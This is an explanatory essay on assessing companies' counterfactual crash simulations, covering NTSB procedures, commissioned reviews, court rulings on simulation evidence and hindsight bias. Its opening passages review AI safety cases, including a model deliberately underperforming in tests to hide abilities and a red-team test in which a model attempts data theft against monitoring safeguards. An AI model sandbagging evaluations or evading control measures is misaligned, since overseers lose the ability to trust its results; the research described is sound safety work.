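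Unlike the pedestrian fragment, this argument has a backup. If each inability is 80% likely and the two are independent, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability is 96%. But a model that deliberately performed badly in tests could hide both abilities, and Barrett and colleagues found no proof that the model had not done this. If the two claims always failed together, the chance would be only 80%. The conclusion also depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities.

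Barrett and colleagues challenged that premise by looking for cases in which people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls.

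The CrowdStrike case is the better counterexample because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur would also have to make a harmful change look innocent. But that may take much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests openly. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research, which affects how harshly to judge the gaps.

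A later safety case builds on DeepMind's but relies more on safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists that case's unresolved defeaters. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would, so a comparison with human abilities could understate the danger. Another is that the top claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000 with no derivation or assessment of confidence. Listing this gap is better than letting readers assume that someone calculated the figure.

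Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and the evaluation group METR has reviewed them. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., January 2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, outlines a different kind of case, for a hypothetical AI agent working inside a company. It proposes that a red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, should make the model try to steal data in a replica of its workplace. If the safeguards stop these attempts, that is evidence they would also stop the model if it turned against the company.

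Evaluation awareness is less of a problem in this test, because the red team makes the model attack rather than relying on it to reveal its intentions. But the developer still has to show that the red team brought out the model's full ability, and that the safeguards work at least as well in the real workplace as in the replica. AISI finds that monitoring, which is often one of those safeguards, is getting harder, so a result for one model may not hold for the next.

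## Judging a simulation offered after an incident

After a crash, a company knows the outcome, usually holds the best data, and may face a lawsuit or an order to stop operating. It can also decide whether to publish a simulation, and it needs only one favourable run to issue a press statement.

Suppose fair simulations of 100 crashes would favour the company in 50. In another 30, the company can get a favourable result by choosing convenient assumptions. In the last 20 it can't, so it publishes nothing. The public then sees 80 favourable statements, of which 50 (about 63%) are sound. If outsiders could rerun every simulation, the company would have more to lose by publishing a bad one. If this deterred it from publishing 25 of the 30 doubtful ones, 50 of the remaining 55 statements (91%) would be sound, even though the simulations themselves were no better.

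### How accident investigators use company analysis

The NTSB depends on the companies it investigates, because often nobody else can decode their logs or explain their software. It therefore makes them parties to the investigation, on terms set out in the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which each company participant signs:

- Only people with useful technical knowledge may take part. Lawyers, insurers and representatives of claimants may not.
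- A party may not withhold any relevant information from the NTSB.
- Parties take part directly only in collecting facts.
- Until the NTSB adopts its final report, parties may not offer opinions or analysis of the accident to anyone outside the investigation.

An NTSB investigator leads each group, whose members sign its notes and record any objections. The leader then writes a factual report. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the parties in the group check this report for accuracy and that it goes into a public file. NTSB staff do the analysis without the parties, although each party may submit its own proposed findings.

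A counterfactual simulation belongs with the proposed findings because its result depends on assumptions. A group can check the speed in a car's log, but the speed at which an imaginary driver would have hit somebody depends on assumptions about that driver. Facts and proposed findings are harder to separate in practice, and the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash included the simulations by Uber and Volvo.

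The party system also leaves out the injured person's side. The NTSB almost never admits outside consultants to its groups, and it excludes anyone representing a claimant. That keeps the lawsuit out of the investigation, but it means the company's engineers help establish the facts while an engineer for the victim cannot.

Companies complain about having to keep quiet during investigations. In April 2018, Tesla left the NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash in California. Tesla said it had withdrawn because the agreement barred it from releasing information for over a year (Fortune, 2018). The NTSB said it had removed Tesla for publishing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla's complaint about the delay was reasonable, since the NTSB did not finish its report on the Uber crash of March 2018 until late 2019. But a company that may speak during an investigation can establish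 its own account before anyone can test it.

Waymo published its 14 mph figure five days after the Santa Monica crash. The NTSB lists Waymo as a party to that investigation. On its face, the rule on outside analysis now discourages Waymo from repeating its claim or answering critics with a fuller calculation. A sensible compromise would be for the NTSB to release the checked positions and speeds early, so that anyone could do the calculation.

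### Reviews that the company pays for

A company can also hire its own investigators, as Cruise did after its taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to Cruise, the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, yet nobody at those meetings mentioned it aloud. Cruise had planned to let a video "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive them.

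The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's, although GM had urged Cruise to mention the dragging in a written report to NHTSA. The firm was still reviewing documents when it reported. It had been unable to interview some people, partly because Cruise had laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, but it did not consider those interviews essential.

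Smith also credits the firm with examining how Cruise had dealt with reporters, apparently without being asked to. He finds the details compelling evidence that Cruise misled the public, but thinks the firm softened this in its conclusions. A commissioned review can therefore be worth reading for its evidence even when its conclusions are cautious.

The technical analysis is harder to use. Smith describes its author, Exponent, as known for working with defendants, and objects to redactions that hide even the number of views the taxi's cameras could capture. In its own summary, Cruise states that the taxi "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian and omits Exponent's finding that braking soon enough would have avoided contact.

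Cruise also notes that Exponent's findings on the causes match Cruise's internal analysis. The match is weaker support if both analyses relied on the same logs and the same account of the software. The engineers who reconstructed the Chandler crashes did not know who the work was for, but nobody can work blind that way after a famous crash. An outside reviewer can still insist on choosing the questions, seeing the raw data and publishing without the client's approval.

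### Animations and simulations in American courts

American law bars the NTSB's conclusions from civil suits for damages, so each side has to make its case with its own witnesses. Courts distinguish between the animations and the simulations those witnesses present. An animation illustrates testimony. If an engineer testifies that a car was going 60 mph and shows a moving picture of it, the picture adds no evidence, and the court mainly checks whether it matches the testimony. If a program calculated the 60 mph, the picture is a simulation, and the program has to be reliable because it is part of the proof. A counterfactual rerun is a simulation in this sense, even if it looks like an animation, because no witness saw the event it depicts.

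Two appeals in Washington State concerned PC-Crash, a program that computes how vehicles move in a collision. They show how much the judgment of a simulation depends on what the program calculates.

*State of Washington v. Kevin Michael Phillips* (2004) concerned a car that left a curving road with a 40 mph limit and sheared through a telephone pole, killing one passenger and critically injuring another. Phillips, the driver, said he had been going 60 mph and swerved to avoid a deer. The prosecution's expert adjusted the speed in the simulation program PC-Crash until the simulated car followed the tyre marks into the pole. He concluded that Phillips had been driving at about 80 mph and had lost control on the curve because of his speed. A defence expert calculated 60 mph from the same marks. The jury convicted Phillips, and the appeal court upheld the use of the simulation because accident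 reconstructionists generally accepted such programs. In its view, objections to how the expert had used the program affected only how much weight the jury should give his testimony.

A year later, in *State v. Sipin*, Judge Becker (2005) reversed a conviction that rested partly on the same program. A convertible had hit a mailbox set in concrete and then a tree, throwing out both occupants and killing one, and the question was which of them had been driving. The prosecution's expert matched the simulated car to the tyre tracks, as in the Phillips case, but then used the program to predict how the men's bodies had moved inside the car. Published tests covered the movement of vehicles and the impact of a pedestrian against the outside of a car, but not the movement of people inside a car during several impacts. The user manual warned that above 25 mph a simulated body could pass through the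 vehicle's outline and rebound unrealistically. An engineer at the program's North American distributor called the expert's use of it "an overextension of the capabilities of the model".

Becker required the party offering a simulation to show three things:

1. The computer was working properly.
2. The inputs and equations are sufficiently complete and accurate, and the other side has received them so that it can challenge them.
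3. The relevant experts generally accept the program for the particular use in question.

The court ordered a new trial without finding that the simulation was wrong. At that trial, the prosecution could try again to show that experts accepted this use.

In both cases, the trial judge heard about the program mainly from the expert who used it. Sipin called no witness at the hearing on the software, and the most damaging evidence about its limits emerged only after the jury convicted him. Disclosure helps little unless the other side has someone who can use the material disclosed.

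Both simulations aimed to show what had happened. Courts have also used simulations to consider what could have happened instead. The Phillips opinion cites a 1974 Louisiana case in which a simulation helped the court decide whether the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to avoid an accident. By Becker's reasoning, this second use needs more support than a reconstruction. Experts may accept a program for calculating how a car slides without accepting its model of how an attentive person would have driven, so the company would have to justify the simulated driver separately.

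### The federal rules

Washington courts ask whether experts generally accept a method. Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires that an expert's testimony help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment wrote into the rule that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving the requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight to give the testimony. The Phillips court did much the same with the expert's use of the software, which a federal judge should now examine before the jury hears the result.

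The last requirement is likely to be the hardest for a counterfactual simulation to meet. A company might show that its driver model came from a careful, published study and that its simulator predicts braking well. The company could still fail to meet it if it started the rerun when a child came into view, then offered the result as proof that nobody could have approached more cautiously.

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when somebody presents a machine's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would extend the same requirements to such evidence. In August 2025 the committee released a version for comment that covered "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commentators considered too broad. Furman reports that in May 2026 the committee held the rule back and redrafted it. The new draft covers artificial intelligence, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably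 produced the evidence, and requires notice to the other side. It defines artificial intelligence to include machine-based systems that make predictions for objectives set by people, which seems broad enough to cover an ordinary crash simulator.

The law firm Proskauer reports that the parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project.

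The delay should matter little for most crash simulations, because a company will usually need an expert to explain them. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the existing rules already make experts show that their AI tools are reliable (abstract in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He sees a gap for other witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

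### How moving pictures affect judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. *The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) tested whether computer animation makes this bias worse. Participants saw traffic accidents either as animations or as text with diagrams, and the study compared how likely the outcome seemed to people who knew it and to people who didn't. The bias was more than twice as large with animations. For example, if knowing the outcome raised the average estimate from 30% to 40% with text, it would raise it from 30% to over 50% with animation.

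Hindsight bias reversed in one condition of the experiment. People who watched an animation that stopped shortly before the collision rated a collision as more likely than did people who had seen it happen. The reversal did not occur with text, or when the animation stopped earlier. A lawyer might pause a video just before impact and ask the jury whether a careful driver would have seen the crash coming, hoping to remove the advantage of hindsight. The experiment suggests that the pause can make the crash look more predictable than the full video would.

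According to The Psychologist, the researchers warned that a clear animation can create "a biased feeling of knowing". In *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making* (Fessel and Roese, 2011), two of them suggest that this happens because a visual reconstruction makes events clearer while hiding gaps in the data. An animator has to show the pedestrian at an exact position in every frame, even if the evidence leaves that position uncertain by two metres.

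The 2006 experiment used animations of accidents, so it is only indirect evidence about counterfactual animations. An animated crash probably tends to hurt the defendant, because jurors conclude that the driver should have seen it coming. A company's animation of a human driver hitting the same pedestrian could help the company, by making a calculated outcome look as certain as the recorded one.

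Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce the bias. Their review and the 2011 paper share an author with the experiment, so they add little independent support, but the remedy takes little effort. A court or regulator could ask for the numerical range of results before anyone sees a picture, and then for several reruns side by side. Viewers who see the pedestrian hit in one rerun and missed in another are less likely to mistake either for a recording.

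### A procedure for testing the claim

Someone faced with a company's simulation can take these steps in order:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, including what the rerun changes, when the change takes effect and what stays fixed. If the company has not supplied these details, ask for them first.
2. Request the recorded positions and speeds of everyone involved, from well before the conflict until every vehicle has finally stopped. In the Cruise crash, a record that ended at the first impact would have left out the dragging.
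3. Request the driver model with all its settings, the simulator's version and validation tests, and a list of every run, including drafts and discarded runs. Ask who commissioned the work and what instructions they gave.
4. Reproduce the original crash and then the company's own result. If the company's inputs don't give the company's answer, go no further until it explains why.
5. Calculate how far each assumption would have to move to reverse the result. Begin with those that the company chose and the recorded data can't settle.
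6. Let the opposing side rerun the event with its own starting moment, approach speed, response time and reactions from other road users, changing several at once if it wishes.
7. Accept only the part of the claim that survives.

The fifth step often needs only a calculator. In a hypothetical crash, an automated car's recorder shows that it hit a cyclist at 10 mph, and its maker claims that an attentive human would have hit the cyclist at 15 mph. In the maker's simulation, the human approaches at 12 metres per second (27 mph), first sees the cyclist 19 metres ahead, responds in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The table shows how much each assumption, changed on its own, would have to change for the human also to hit the cyclist at 10 mph.

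| Assumption | Maker's value | Value that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 1 second | 0.85 seconds |
| Moment the cyclist comes into view | As the maker marked it | 0.15 seconds earlier |
| Approach speed | 27 mph | 25 mph |
| Braking rate | 7 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |

The braking assumption is unlikely to reverse the claim by itself, since 8.9 is more than even Waymo's NIEON model allows. But attentive people can easily differ by 0.15 seconds in response time, and two analysts could differ by as much about when the cyclist came into view. If the claim concerns only the emergency response, those two assumptions are the first to check. If the maker claims that its whole driving system is safer, approach speed is the first to check, because the system chose it. Smaller changes to several assumptions at once could also remove the advantage.

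### Secrecy, privacy and missing data

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some logs and video. Detailed logs can show competitors how the software classifies objects and predicts their movements, and video may show an injured child or the faces of passersby. The amount of this data needed for a rerun depends on what the rerun replaces.

A rerun that replaces the driving software with a simulated human doesn't use the software. To repeat it, an outsider needs the positions and speeds, the visible surroundings and the driver model. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason for withholding these inputs, particularly if the company has already published the driver model. The company can also release the movements as a table of numbers, without showing anyone's face.

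When a simulation replaces the old software with new software, as in Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, nobody can repeat it without the company's code. A regulator or a court-appointed expert could run it on the company's computers, choosing the inputs and adding other scenes to look for side effects. The NTSB already has a similar arrangement for documents, under which companies may mark records as commercially sensitive but must still hand them over. Courts can also limit who sees evidence without keeping it from the other side's expert.

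When access to a simulation is confidential, the public has to trust somebody else's check. A regulator may lack the staff to run the simulation, or may never look at it closely. It should therefore publish whether it reproduced the company's figure and which changes reversed the result. It could do so in a few sentences without revealing any code.

If a company publishes a favourable figure but shows nobody the inputs, readers should give the figure no more weight than any other statement by an interested party, and judge the crash on the remaining evidence. They may also be more suspicious than if the company had said nothing, since it disclosed the part that helped it. But withholding data does not prove the company was at fault. In the example of 100 crashes, silence always meant an unfavourable result, whereas real companies also keep quiet on legal advice or because the NTSB requires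 it.

If a regulator has the inputs, it is best to wait for its findings and not treat its silence as approval. In the Santa Monica case, that means accepting the speeds in the NTSB's account but treating the 14 mph figure as Waymo's own estimate until one of the two agencies reports that it has checked the calculation.
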